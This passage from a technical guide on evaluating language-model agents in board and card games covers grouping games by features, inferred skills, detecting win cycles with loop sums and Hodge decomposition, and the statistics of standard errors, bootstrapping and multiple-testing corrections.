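Ten scores per agent are hard to take in, so an evaluator may want to average over similar games, but a poor choice of groups can hide the differences again. Terra averages 51.0% in the six games where spatial planning is central and 49.0% in the other four. The first group combines two of Terra's best games, Brass and Ark Nova, with four of its weaker ones, while the second combines Century with Splendor. An evaluator who saw only the two averages would conclude that Terra plays both kinds of game about equally well.

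Grouping the games by two features works better. Terra averages 38% in the four games where spatial planning is central and no information is hidden (Azul, Harmonies, Carcassonne and Castles of Burgundy), compared with 58% in the other six. Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code shows the opposite pattern, averaging 85% in those four games and 60% in the other six.

Qwen's advantage in the four spatial games could come from skill at spatial planning when everything is in the open, or from the lack of an "engine" to build. An engine means assets that make later actions require fewer resources or produce more. Zhang and colleagues rated how far each game lets players build one. All six of the other games got a 2 and none of the four spatial games did, so these ten games can't separate the two explanations.

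Choosing the groups after seeing the results also exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose Terra were equally good at all ten games. The published uncertainty ranges imply that luck would typically move each score by about 11 points, so its three best scores would still average about 23 points more than its three worst. The actual gap between the two groups is 38 points. Some of that gap is probably real, but new matches would likely show a smaller one.

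Researchers can also check a result by leaving out one game at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code and in OpenCode. In the four games where hidden information is central, Qwen Code scored 8.3 points lower on average, but this difference disappeared when they left out Ark Nova. In the four open spatial games, Qwen Code scored 29.7 points higher on average, and its lead was at least 25.7 points whichever game they left out. The average difference across the six games outside this spatial group was zero, because Qwen Code scored 20.8 points higher in Splendor and slightly higher in some other games, but 33.3 points lower in Ark Nova and somewhat lower in 7 Wonders.

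Evaluators should group games by their rules before looking at the results, and publish each game's score beside the group averages. They can then test whether a pattern holds in new games with the same features.

### Asking experts what each game demands

An evaluator can rate how much of each skill a game demands, instead of sorting games into groups. For Google's Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate ten games from 0 to 5 on six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. For each skill, the team then averaged a model's results across the games, giving more weight to games that demand more of that skill.

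Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly level in the first combined ranking, at 247.0 and 243.3. Opus scored higher in planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol scored higher in the other three skills and beat Opus at poker by 118 games to 82.

These profiles can miss a serious weakness because every game contributes to every skill score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest combined ranking and is at or near the top for all six skills, yet it came last of 39 models in one of the ten games. In that game, it used more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model. Before deciding that the model lacks a skill, an evaluator should check whether it ran out of time or sent invalid moves.

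### Measuring the demands by simulation

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured the properties of games by simulating play instead of asking experts. Its software generates two-player betting games with hidden cards, similar to poker but with new rules. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches of 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and the models swapped seats and played again under the same conditions.

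The simulations used simple automatic players, so the measurements did not depend on how the language models performed. They covered five properties:

- **State space:** how many different situations the players reach in 3,000 randomly played deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the comparison between a player's options depends on what happens in the rest of the deal.
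- **Opponent dependence:** how much that comparison depends on how the opponent plays.
- **Information:** how much a simple search program gains by taking its own private cards into account.
- **Precision:** how much a player loses by choosing a neighbouring option, such as a slightly different bet, instead of the best one.

The names are only approximate. For example, a game with a single guess about a hidden coin needs no planning, but it would get the maximum score for temporal contingency because both unseen cards or coins and later moves count toward the score.

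Shadarevian and colleagues measured strength in chips. They fitted one number per model so that the difference between two numbers predicts the margin, meaning one model's gain minus the other's. The numbers range from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama-3.3-70b, with an average of zero. They then estimated each model's strength separately in every game and fitted this equation:

strength in a game = average strength + b₁ × state space + b₂ × temporal contingency + b₃ × opponent dependence + b₄ × precision + b₅ × information

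Each property is in standard deviations above or below the average game. Each slope b is the change in a model's strength when one property rises by one standard deviation and the other four stay the same. Gemma-4-31b has a slope of 0.19 chips for information and an overall strength of +0.05. Its predicted strength is therefore about +0.24 in a game one standard deviation above average on information and average on the other properties, and about −0.14 in a game one standard deviation below average on information.

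A slope compares a model with the other models. The twelve strengths add up to zero in every game, so one model can rise only if others fall. GPT-6 Astra and Llama both have slopes of about −0.3 for information, so part of Gemma's gain may reflect their losses.

A slope may also reflect wider gaps between models rather than a special talent. For temporal contingency, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both have slopes of +0.37, while Qwen-3.5 has −0.32 and Llama −0.63. The stronger models pull further ahead as temporal contingency increases, and the gap between the best and worst models grows from 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency to 5.0 in the third with the most. Of the 60 slopes tested, 11 were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and six of these were for temporal contingency.

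Other features of a game can distort the slopes. Games with a larger state space tend to have longer rulebooks, the longest of which has about 39,000 characters. When Shadarevian and colleagues added rulebook length to the equation, Llama's slope for state space shrank from −0.51 to −0.20. Much of Llama's apparent trouble with large games may therefore have come from their long instructions.

### How much the choice of game matters

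Shadarevian and colleagues also compared how much the models differ in average strength with how much each model rises and falls from game to game. They measured the first as the variance of the models' averages. They measured the second, called the interaction, as the variance of what remains after subtracting each model's average. Luck contributes to both variances, so they estimated its share and removed it.

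For all twelve models, the variance from the interaction between model and game was 0.34 times the variance between models. Llama was so much weaker than the rest that it accounted for most of the variance between models. Without Llama, the ratio was 0.65, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 1.31. The averages of the other eleven models have a standard deviation of about 0.44 chips, and a typical model's strength varies between games by about 0.36 chips. Without the correction for luck, the ratio would have been 1.58, and the choice of game would have appeared to matter more than the choice of model.

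To predict how a model will do in a new game, it also helps to know whether its strength changes gradually as the properties of the game change, or jumps between similar games. Shadarevian and colleagues call such jumps "local jaggedness". They predict a model's strength in each game from the other 49, using a smooth curve over the five properties, and compare the prediction with the result:

jaggedness = √(variance of the prediction errors − variance expected from luck)

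If the second variance is larger than the first, they set jaggedness to zero. They also divide strengths by each game's typical payoff size so that high-stakes games don't dominate.

Llama has a jaggedness of 0.35, Qwen-3.5 has 0.17 and the others have 0.12 or less. The method can't reliably separate models that differ by less than about 0.1, so the order of the other ten means little. Low jaggedness isn't necessarily a sign of skill, since a model can be consistently mediocre. An apparent jump may also be a gradual change in some property that nobody measured.

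### Inferring skills from the results

All these methods need someone to decide which properties matter. A statistical model can instead infer skills from the results. In a simple version, it gives each agent a few numbers for its skills and each game a few numbers for its demands, then multiplies each skill by the matching demand and adds up the products. If agent L has skills of 2 and 1 and agent M has skills of 1 and 2, L leads 2 to 1 in a game that demands only the first skill, and they tie at 3 in a game that demands both equally. Fitting the model means searching for the skill and demand numbers that best match all the results together.

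*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) uses a small set of inferred skills in this way. Its data come from *TextArena* (2025), a platform with more than 57 text-based games and its own list of skills, such as memory and deception. The paper fits its framework to about 38,000 matches between 57 models in 30 games, including some with human players. Evaluators can use the inferred skills to find models with similar profiles, or to predict results on other tasks such as math problems.

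The framework also separates a model's reliability (avoiding timeouts and repeated invalid moves) from its proficiency (winning the games that end normally). An agent that fails to finish 40% of its games and wins half of the rest has the same 30% win rate as an agent that finishes every game and wins 30% of them. The first probably needs a better harness, while the second needs to play better.

Games that end prematurely can dominate a benchmark's results. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In a version that restricted what the models could observe, Mistral Large 3 forfeited 310 of 357 trials before playing a move, and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 313. Their low scores there provide almost no evidence of how well they play xiangqi. Counting only finished games can also skew the comparison, because a model that breaks down in complicated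 positions will mostly finish the simpler ones.

Inferred skills have no names, and there may be too little data to find many of them. Shadarevian and colleagues looked for patterns that several models share in how their strength varies between games. The first pattern explained 38% of the variation, above the 33% threshold for chance. The second explained 16%, no more than chance could produce. Even the first pattern largely reflected the wider gap between strong and weak models in games with high temporal contingency. Because 50 games and twelve models supported only one shared pattern, a chart of six skills inferred from ten games would deserve little trust.

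### Why a ranking can still predict new games

Despite these differences, a ranking from nine of the board games predicts the tenth fairly well, with 83.9% accuracy. In Brass, for example, there are 62 pairs of configurations, leaving out ties, and the ranking from the other nine games orders 53 of them correctly. Five of the nine mistakes involve Terra, which was seventh in that ranking but second in Brass.

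Most comparisons were easy because the configurations differed so much in general strength, with average scores from 16% to 76%. Kimi-K2.7-Code, for example, scored lower than Sol in every game with either harness. An unusual pattern of scores across games matters mainly when two agents have similar averages.

Averaging over many games also reduces the effect of luck. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly divided each game's 48 matches in half and calculated the rank correlation between the two halves. In Splendor the average correlation was only 0.18, while the ranking from the other nine games had a correlation of 0.49 with the full Splendor results. The comparison favours the nine-game ranking because it uses far more matches, but an evaluator with few matches in a game faces the same imbalance. For a game like Splendor, the general ranking may be a better guide than a few matches in the game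 itself. Ark Nova was the only game where the correlation between the two halves (0.69) was higher than the correlation between the full results and the ranking from the other nine games (0.60). It probably requires something that the other games reward less.

Rankings from the generated card games carry over to other games even better. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strengths in ten newly generated betting games before any matches took place, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. They also built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The original leaderboard's correlation with the results was between 0.66 and 0.88 in each game, and 0.95 when they combined the six. Most of the agreement remained after they accounted for each model's score on LMArena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, so the games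 seem to measure something beyond general capability.

A high correlation is easier to get when the models range widely in strength. The leaderboard separates strong models from weak ones much better than it separates the top six from one another. The ranking also depends on what counts as success. Leaderboards based on 12 randomly chosen games had a typical correlation of 0.94 with the full one, but counting wins instead of chips reduced the correlation to 0.77. Some models win often by small margins, and they rank higher when only wins count.

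Strength in a single game can also depend on the opponents. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard and beat Llama by an average of 3.2 chips per game, but its strength in one three-card game was −0.95. Astra had worked out the theoretically sound strategy for that game, which includes bluffing with the lowest card. Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff.

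## Checking head-to-head results for cycles

Astra's bluffs lost chips because Llama always called. The same bluffs could have won chips against an opponent that folds more often. A rating can't capture this because it gives each agent one number for all opponents. To find out whether results depend on who plays whom, an evaluator needs a pairwise win table, with a row and a column for each agent. Each cell shows how often the row's agent beat the column's agent.

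A table of head-to-head results for eleven agents has 55 win rates, one for each pair. Eleven ratings provide only ten independent differences, so they can't reproduce most tables exactly.

In the poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with ten models, GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Part of the explanation is that the ranking is based on chips, while the head-to-head table is based on matches won. Grok 4 won by large margins against opponents that suited it, such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Evaluators comparing a ranking with a head-to-head table should use the same measure for both.

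### Three agents that beat each other in a circle

Suppose three invented agents, P, Q and R, play each other equally often, with these win rates:

| | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Q | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| R | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each 70% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings depend only on the row totals in the table of head-to-head results, so many different tables produce the same ratings. P, Q and R each get 1500, as they would if every pairing were even. The ratings therefore predict a 50% win rate for each pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

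No other ratings would fit either. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points. If P is 147 points above Q, and Q is 147 points above R, then P is 294 points above R. P should then beat R 84% of the time, but it wins only 30%.

The general test for this uses log-odds, which for a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For 70%, this is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Adding the log-odds round the loop gives

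P against Q + Q against R + R against P = 0.847 + 0.847 + 0.847 = 2.54

If ratings fitted the table, the sum would be 0, because each term would be a difference between two ratings and (P − Q) + (Q − R) + (R − P) = 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, conversely, if the sum is zero for every group of three agents, some set of ratings reproduces the whole table. One way to find these ratings is to give one agent a rating of 0 and every other agent its log-odds of beating that agent. Because every sum is zero, these ratings also predict the results between the other agents.

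Real tables never pass the test exactly, because luck alone moves the sums away from zero. Another problem is that a win rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. A common way to avoid this is to add half a win to each side, which turns a record of 10–0 into 10.5–0.5, with log-odds of about 3.

### Splitting a table into a transitive and a cyclic part

Most tables are neither perfectly ordered nor purely circular. The Hodge decomposition, which mathematicians adapted from geometry, divides a table into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't:

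1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, and enter 0 for each agent against itself.
2. Average each agent's row. This average is the agent's rating on the log-odds scale.
3. For every pair, subtract one rating from the other. These differences make up the transitive part.
4. Subtract the transitive part from the actual log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

Suppose P now beats Q 80% of the time, Q beats R 70% and R beats P 60%. The three ratings are +0.33 for P, −0.18 for Q and −0.15 for R.

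| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 80% | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Q against R | 70% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| R against P | 60% | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

With three agents, the cyclic part is the same for every pair and equals a third of the loop sum. Summed over the three pairs, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds, so an evaluator can report each part's share of the total. Here the cyclic part accounts for 83%, so a leaderboard that put P first would leave out most of the pattern in the head-to-head results.

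The procedure needs a result for every pair. If some agents have never played each other, the table can also contain inconsistencies that no group of three reveals. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes these as a third, "harmonic" component. For example, A may beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat A, while A has never played C and B has never played D.

### A rating with extra numbers

One might hope to represent cycles by giving each agent several skill scores instead of one rating. That doesn't work if the game weights the skills in the same way for every pairing, because the weighted scores then add up to a single number per agent. Balduzzi and colleagues instead proposed multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent a rating r and, in its simplest form, two extra numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds that agent i beats agent j are

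(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (aᵢ × bⱼ − bᵢ × aⱼ)

The second bracket can raise P's odds against Q, Q's against R and R's against P at the same time. In the 70% cycle, equal ratings and the extra numbers (1, 0) for P, (0, 0.85) for Q and (−1, −0.85) for R give log-odds of 0.85 in all three pairings, which matches the 70% win rate. An agent's extra numbers have meaning only in combination with an opponent's, so they are not scores for attack or defence.

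Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's leading players in 2016 and 2017, and an older program called Zen. They looked closely at Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
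|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, and the extended rating gave the right one in all three. This is good evidence that the extra numbers can describe a cycle, but weaker evidence that they can forecast one. Both systems were tested on results they had already been fitted to, the extended one had more adjustable numbers, and earlier research had already identified these three programs as a cycle.

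As a harder test, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, hid 20% of the results in tables from many games and predicted them from the rest. Methods that give each player more than one number predicted better than Elo on average, especially in games with many cycles, such as Colonel Blotto. But in tables of pure noise, the extra numbers made the predictions worse.

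### A poor fit without a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues also object to treating every failure of Elo as a sign of cycles. A table is transitive if, whenever one agent tends to beat a second and the second tends to beat a third, the first also tends to beat the third. Elo has the stricter requirement that the table be additive, meaning that the log-odds of the first agent beating the third equal the log-odds of the first beating the second plus those of the second beating the third.

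Their example has three players. Suppose S beats both T and U 55% of the time, and T beats U 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and the order is S, T, U. But T wins more games in total than S because it beats U so often. Elo therefore rates T 77 points above S and predicts that T will win 61% of their games, when it wins only 45%.

The loop sum for these players is 2.94, larger than the 2.54 of the genuine cycle. The Hodge decomposition also gives them a cyclic part of 0.98 per pair. Both methods measure how far a table is from being additive, so a large "cyclic part" does not necessarily mean that the players beat each other in a cycle.

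To find actual cycles, an evaluator should ignore the margins and look only at who beats whom, since transitivity depends only on that, as Vadori and Savani (2023) stress in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*. They also show that multidimensional Elo and the method of Bertrand and colleagues can get the order of a transitive table wrong, and that in rare cases Bertrand and colleagues' method splits such a table into purely cyclic parts.

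The check works as follows:

1. For each pair, draw an arrow from the agent that wins more often to the one that wins less often.
2. Look for groups of three in which the arrows form a circle. If every pair has a winner, there is no need to search for longer circles, because any longer circle contains a circle of three, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains.
3. If there are none, the table is transitive, and any large errors in the Elo predictions come from uneven margins or from luck.
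4. If there are some, note the closest pairing in each circle. A circle with win rates of 70%, 70% and 51% disappears if a few games in the last pairing go the other way.

For n agents, the number of circles can also be calculated from s, the number of opponents that each agent beats:

circles of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over agents of s(s − 1)/2

The first term counts all groups of three agents. The second counts the groups without a cycle, because each of those has exactly one agent that beats both others.

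When the table is transitive but Elo fits badly, Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving each agent two numbers, strength and consistency. The predicted log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both agents' consistencies. A consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. S, T and U fit this formula with strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 and consistencies of 0.07, 2 and 1, respectively. S is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps its games close.

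### How common cycles are

If a coin toss decided every pairing, a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of results do. In professional tennis, *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) found cycles in 12.4% of the men's groups it examined and 13.9% of the women's. Both figures are about halfway between the 0% of a perfect order and the 25% expected by chance. Many tennis players have met only a few times, so some of the cycles are probably due to luck.

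In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used databases of more than a billion games between people. They found the most cycles among players rated roughly 1300 to 1700, and fewer among beginners and experts. This fits an earlier hypothesis that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where strategies that counter one another are most varied at middling skill.

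The cycles in this study are between groups of players with similar ratings, not between individuals. Neighbouring groups are almost equally strong, so small errors can change which one appears to beat the other. Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the Elo prediction instead, which can't create a cycle by itself. This may have reduced the number of cycles found among the highest and lowest ratings, where there are fewer players.

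Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players, using 4.7 million games between strong chess players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a real-time war game. The chess results became more transitive as the minimum number of games per pair rose, and the main pattern was fully transitive among pairs with more than 80 games. This suggests that many apparent cycles in sparse data are noise. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

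There is less evidence about language models. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 models play five board games and drew an arrow between each pair based on a best-of-three match. They counted only eight loops in chess but 93 in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the largest of which contained 17 of the 20 models. They conclude that the models' abilities don't carry over from one opponent to another.

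That conclusion is too strong for the data. A model that wins 60% of its games against an opponent loses a best-of-three match 35% of the time. The size of the largest loop is also weak evidence, because 20 models whose results were all coin tosses would almost certainly form one loop containing every model. Chess had few loops partly because most of its games ended in draws, which produce no arrow.

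If we treat each model's average wins per round as the number of opponents it beat, the formula for circles gives about 105 circles among the 1,140 groups of three in Gomoku, or 9%. Chance alone would produce about 285. Averaging over three rounds tends to make this estimate too high, so the models seem to have had a fairly clear order in Gomoku, with some circles that might disappear with more games.

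Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands of poker, a much larger sample. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent, so it can't be part of a cycle. o3 had a losing record only against GPT-5.2, so it can't be part of one either. Any cycles in that tournament must be among the other eight models.

*Can LLMs Rank?* reviews research in which language models acting as judges often produce cycles. A model may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and weaker judges do this more often. If a benchmark uses a model to decide who won, a cycle in its results may come from the judge rather than the players.

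### How the choice of opponents changes ratings

When a table isn't additive, ratings also depend on which opponents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats raises the agent's rating. In the 70% cycle, Q beats R and P loses to R. Suppose the organisers enter extra copies of R, the copies are evenly matched with one another, and every pair still plays equally often.

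| Agent | One R | Two copies of R | Ten copies of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1500 | 1465 | 1391 |
| Q | 1500 | 1535 | 1609 |
| Each R | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |

With ten copies, Q is 218 points above P, and the ratings predict that Q will beat P 78% of the time. Q still beats P only 30% of the time, because no agent has become better or worse.

The schedule can have the same effect without any copies. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever a table isn't additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games the agents play. If P and R never meet, P comes first because it beats Q and Q beats R, but if P and Q never meet, Q comes first because it beats R and R beats P. In an additive table, copies and the schedule would affect the ratings only through luck, since Elo correctly allows for opponents'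 strength.

Language-model benchmarks often include near-copies, such as two versions of one model or one model in two harnesses. In the Civilization V benchmark, an agent unusually good at exploiting the built-in AI's habits could get a higher rating than it would against a more varied field. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with the four models it never played against also relies on the results being additive.

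An evaluator can test for this problem by leaving out one opponent, or one family of similar models, and fitting the ratings again. If two agents change places, the evaluator should report which opponents their order depends on. Balduzzi and colleagues also designed an alternative ranking, Nash averaging, that doesn't change when copies of an agent are added.

### What a cycle reveals about strategy

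No single order can describe results that contain a cycle, but the results alone don't show why the agents beat each other. In a war game, an agent that attacks early may beat one that neglects its army to build up its economy. The builder may outgrow and beat an agent that spends heavily on defence, and the defender may survive the early attack and win later. If P attacks early, Q builds and R defends, this could produce the cycle in the table.

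Other causes could produce the same table. One model might have a specific weakness, like Llama's habit of calling every bet, or a harness might run out of time against an opponent whose games tend to be long. In a game with more than two players, P may finish above Q because a neighbour keeps attacking Q. An evaluator should read some of the games and check whether P still beats Q when P doesn't attack early.

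The absence of a cycle doesn't show that agents play alike. One agent may win through science and another through conquest, and the stronger may beat everyone. Agents that vary their strategies can also hide a cycle among those strategies. For example, attacking might beat building, building beat defending, and defending beat attacking. If P, Q and R were otherwise equally skilled and each chose among these strategies at random with equal probability, every pairing would still come out at 50%.

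To find a cycle of that kind, the evaluator has to compare strategies instead of agents. One way is to have the same model play both sides of a two-player game, telling it to attack on one side and build on the other, and then repeat this for the other two pairings of strategies. Because both sides use the same model and harness, any lasting advantage must come from the instructions or from how well the model carries them out.

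## Telling real differences from noise

Splitting results by strategy, game or opponent leaves fewer games behind each number, so luck affects it more. MiniMax-M2.5's high diplomacy rating, for example, is based on only 15 games. Before trying to explain a rating like this, an evaluator should work out how easily an average player could have got it by luck.

### Precision and the number of games

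Suppose an agent plays n independent two-player games and wins each with probability p. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its observed and true win rates, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 15 games at even strength, this is √(0.25/15) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points.

Converting this to Elo requires knowing how many rating points correspond to one percentage point of win rate. A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) Elo points, and the slope of that curve is 400/(ln 10 × p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 the slope is 695, or about 7 Elo points per percentage point. The standard error for n games between nearly even agents is therefore about 347/√n Elo points, which is about 90 for 15 games.

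| Games | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of Elo rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.9 points | 90 | ±176 |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 45 | ±88 |
| 240 | 3.2 points | 22 | ±44 |

Halving a rating's standard error takes four times as many games. If an evaluator divides an agent's games evenly among four strategies, each of the four ratings therefore has twice the standard error of a single rating based on all the games.

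The usual 5% test calls a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, luck would push the result below the line half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, the evaluator needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = (2.8 × 347/d)²

Detecting that an agent is 100 points better than a baseline player takes about 95 games, and detecting a 50-point difference takes about 380. Detecting a difference of the same size between two ratings, such as an agent's science and conquest ratings, takes twice as many games for each rating, because both ratings are uncertain.

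### Why players in one game are not independent

Because one good or bad start affects all seven of an agent's comparisons in an eight-player game, 15 games don't provide 105 independent results.

With k evenly matched players, an agent is equally likely to finish in any place, so the variance of its placement score is (k + 1)/(12(k − 1)). This is 0.25 for two players and 0.107 for eight. An eight-player game therefore provides as much information about an agent as about 2.3 independent two-player games (0.25/0.107).

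For eight-player games, the standard error is then about 227/√n Elo points, where n is the number of games. With 15 games it is 59 points, but an evaluator who treated the 105 comparisons in those games as independent would underestimate it at 34. Detecting a 100-point lead over the baseline takes about 41 games, and a 50-point lead takes about 162.

These formulas assume evenly matched players. A method called the bootstrap doesn't need that assumption:

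1. Draw games at random from the data until there are as many as in the original set. Allow repeats, so that some games appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the players and results from each drawn game together.
3. Recalculate the ratings from the drawn games, including any adjustments, such as the one for civilizations.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of an agent's ratings is its uncertainty range.

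Zhang and colleagues did this 5,000 times for each of their ten board games. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 79.2% in Brass, with a range of 54.5% to 100%. Its ranges for single games are 43 percentage points wide on average, while the range for its average over all ten games is 14 points wide. The single-game ranges are about √10 times as wide, as expected when an evaluator divides the data into ten equal parts.

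If matches share a starting position, the evaluator should draw them as one unit. Shadarevian and colleagues, for example, kept together the two deals in which a pair of models swapped seats.

The bootstrap can fail in small groups. Qwen3.7-Plus came last in all twelve of its Century matches, so every redrawn set gave it 0%, and its published range is 0% to 0%. Yet an agent that avoids last place in 22% of matches would come last twelve times in a row about 5% of the time.

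### The p-values in the Civilization V benchmark

Chen and colleagues single out two per-strategy ratings as better than the built-in AI's, MiniMax's for diplomacy (n = 15) and Kimi-K2.5's for domination with briefings (n = 17), and report p < 0.001 for both. That p-value means an agent only as strong as the built-in AI would get a rating this far from 1500 less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers don't explain how they calculated the p-values or define n, which is presumably the number of games.

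The standard error of an overall rating can be estimated from its p-value. MiniMax's Briefed configuration has a rating of 1491, which is 9 points below 1500. Its p-value of 0.3635 corresponds to a distance of 0.91 standard errors, so one standard error is about 10 points. The table repeats this calculation for the other three configurations that are level with the built-in AI and compares the results with the formulas above.

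| Configuration | Games | Standard error implied by the p-value | If all comparisons were independent | Counting whole games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, Briefed | 167 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Briefed | 118 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen-3.5, Briefed | 76 | 12 | 15 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Simple | 28 | 20 | 25 | 43 |

The implied errors are less than half as large as those in the last column. They are approximate because the published ratings are rounded, but the gap suggests that the paper's test treats comparisons from the same game as independent.

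Counting whole games, rather than treating each comparison as independent, matters most for the small groups. Kimi's domination rating of 1612 puts it 15.6 percentage points above an even result against opponents rated 1500. The standard error for 17 whole games is 7.9 points, so p is about 0.05. Treating the 119 comparisons as independent would give p = 0.0007, in line with the published claim. For MiniMax's diplomacy rating, counting whole games gives p of about 0.001 using the higher of its two published figures and 0.01 using the lower. The evidence is therefore weak for Kimi but still fairly strong for MiniMax.

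The effect of briefings on Sonnet also becomes less certain. Sonnet's fall of 99 points comes from 28 games and has a standard error of about 60 points, so luck could explain it. Kimi's gain of 67 points is smaller but more certain, because it comes from 167 games and has a standard error of about 25. Chen and colleagues plan to release game-level data, which would let anyone replace these rough estimates with ones based on resampling whole games.

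### Testing many cells at once

The benchmark has 56 possible cells, each a combination of configuration and victory type. If every configuration were exactly as good as the built-in AI at everything, about three cells would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. The chance of at least one such false alarm would be about 94% if the cells were independent. The domination rating that stood out had a p-value of 0.05, which is unremarkable among 56 cells, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests.

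The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 56 cells, a result would need a p-value below 0.0009. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, is less severe. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below a chosen level, such as 5%:

1. Sort all m p-values from smallest to largest, including those of uninteresting cells.
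2. Give the p-value at rank k the threshold 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Here is an invented list of six:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.017 | No |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.033 | No |
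| 5 | 0.045 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | No |

The third result is the last one that meets its threshold, so the procedure accepts the first three, including the one with a p-value of 0.020, which exceeds its own threshold. The evaluator would have accepted five results without correction and only one with Bonferroni.

An experiment can be too small to pass a corrected test, whatever its results. Zhang and colleagues compared two harnesses for Qwen3.8-Max in Splendor, using six pairs of matched scenarios. Qwen Code did better than OpenCode in all six, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. If the harnesses performed equally well, the chance of all six results favoring the same one would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 0.031. Correcting for the study's four comparisons raised this to 0.125. No outcome could have given a lower p-value, and the test would have needed at least eight pairs to get below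 0.05. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call for a repeat instead of claiming a general effect.

### How much of the variation is real

Even if no single cell passes a test, the cells may vary more than luck would allow. Luck adds to the variation, so an evaluator can estimate the real part by subtraction:

true variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

The table applies this to the placement scores of three configurations in the ten board games, using standard errors derived from Zhang and colleagues' published ranges. All figures are standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) in percentage points.

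| Configuration | Observed spread | Expected from luck | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DSH | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Most of Terra's unevenness is probably real, while most of Sol's could be luck. DeepSeek's scores all lie between 58.3% and 66.7%. With only twelve matches per game, even an agent equally strong in every game would normally have much more scattered scores. Subtracting the variation expected from chance therefore gives a negative number, which evaluators normally replace with zero. New matches would probably make DeepSeek look less consistent.

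Ten scores are too few for a precise estimate, so it is better to combine scores from many agents. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for their card games, where the observed variance was 0.48, of which luck accounted for 0.22.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling pulls each cell's rating towards the agent's overall rating, and pulls hardest on the cells with the least data:

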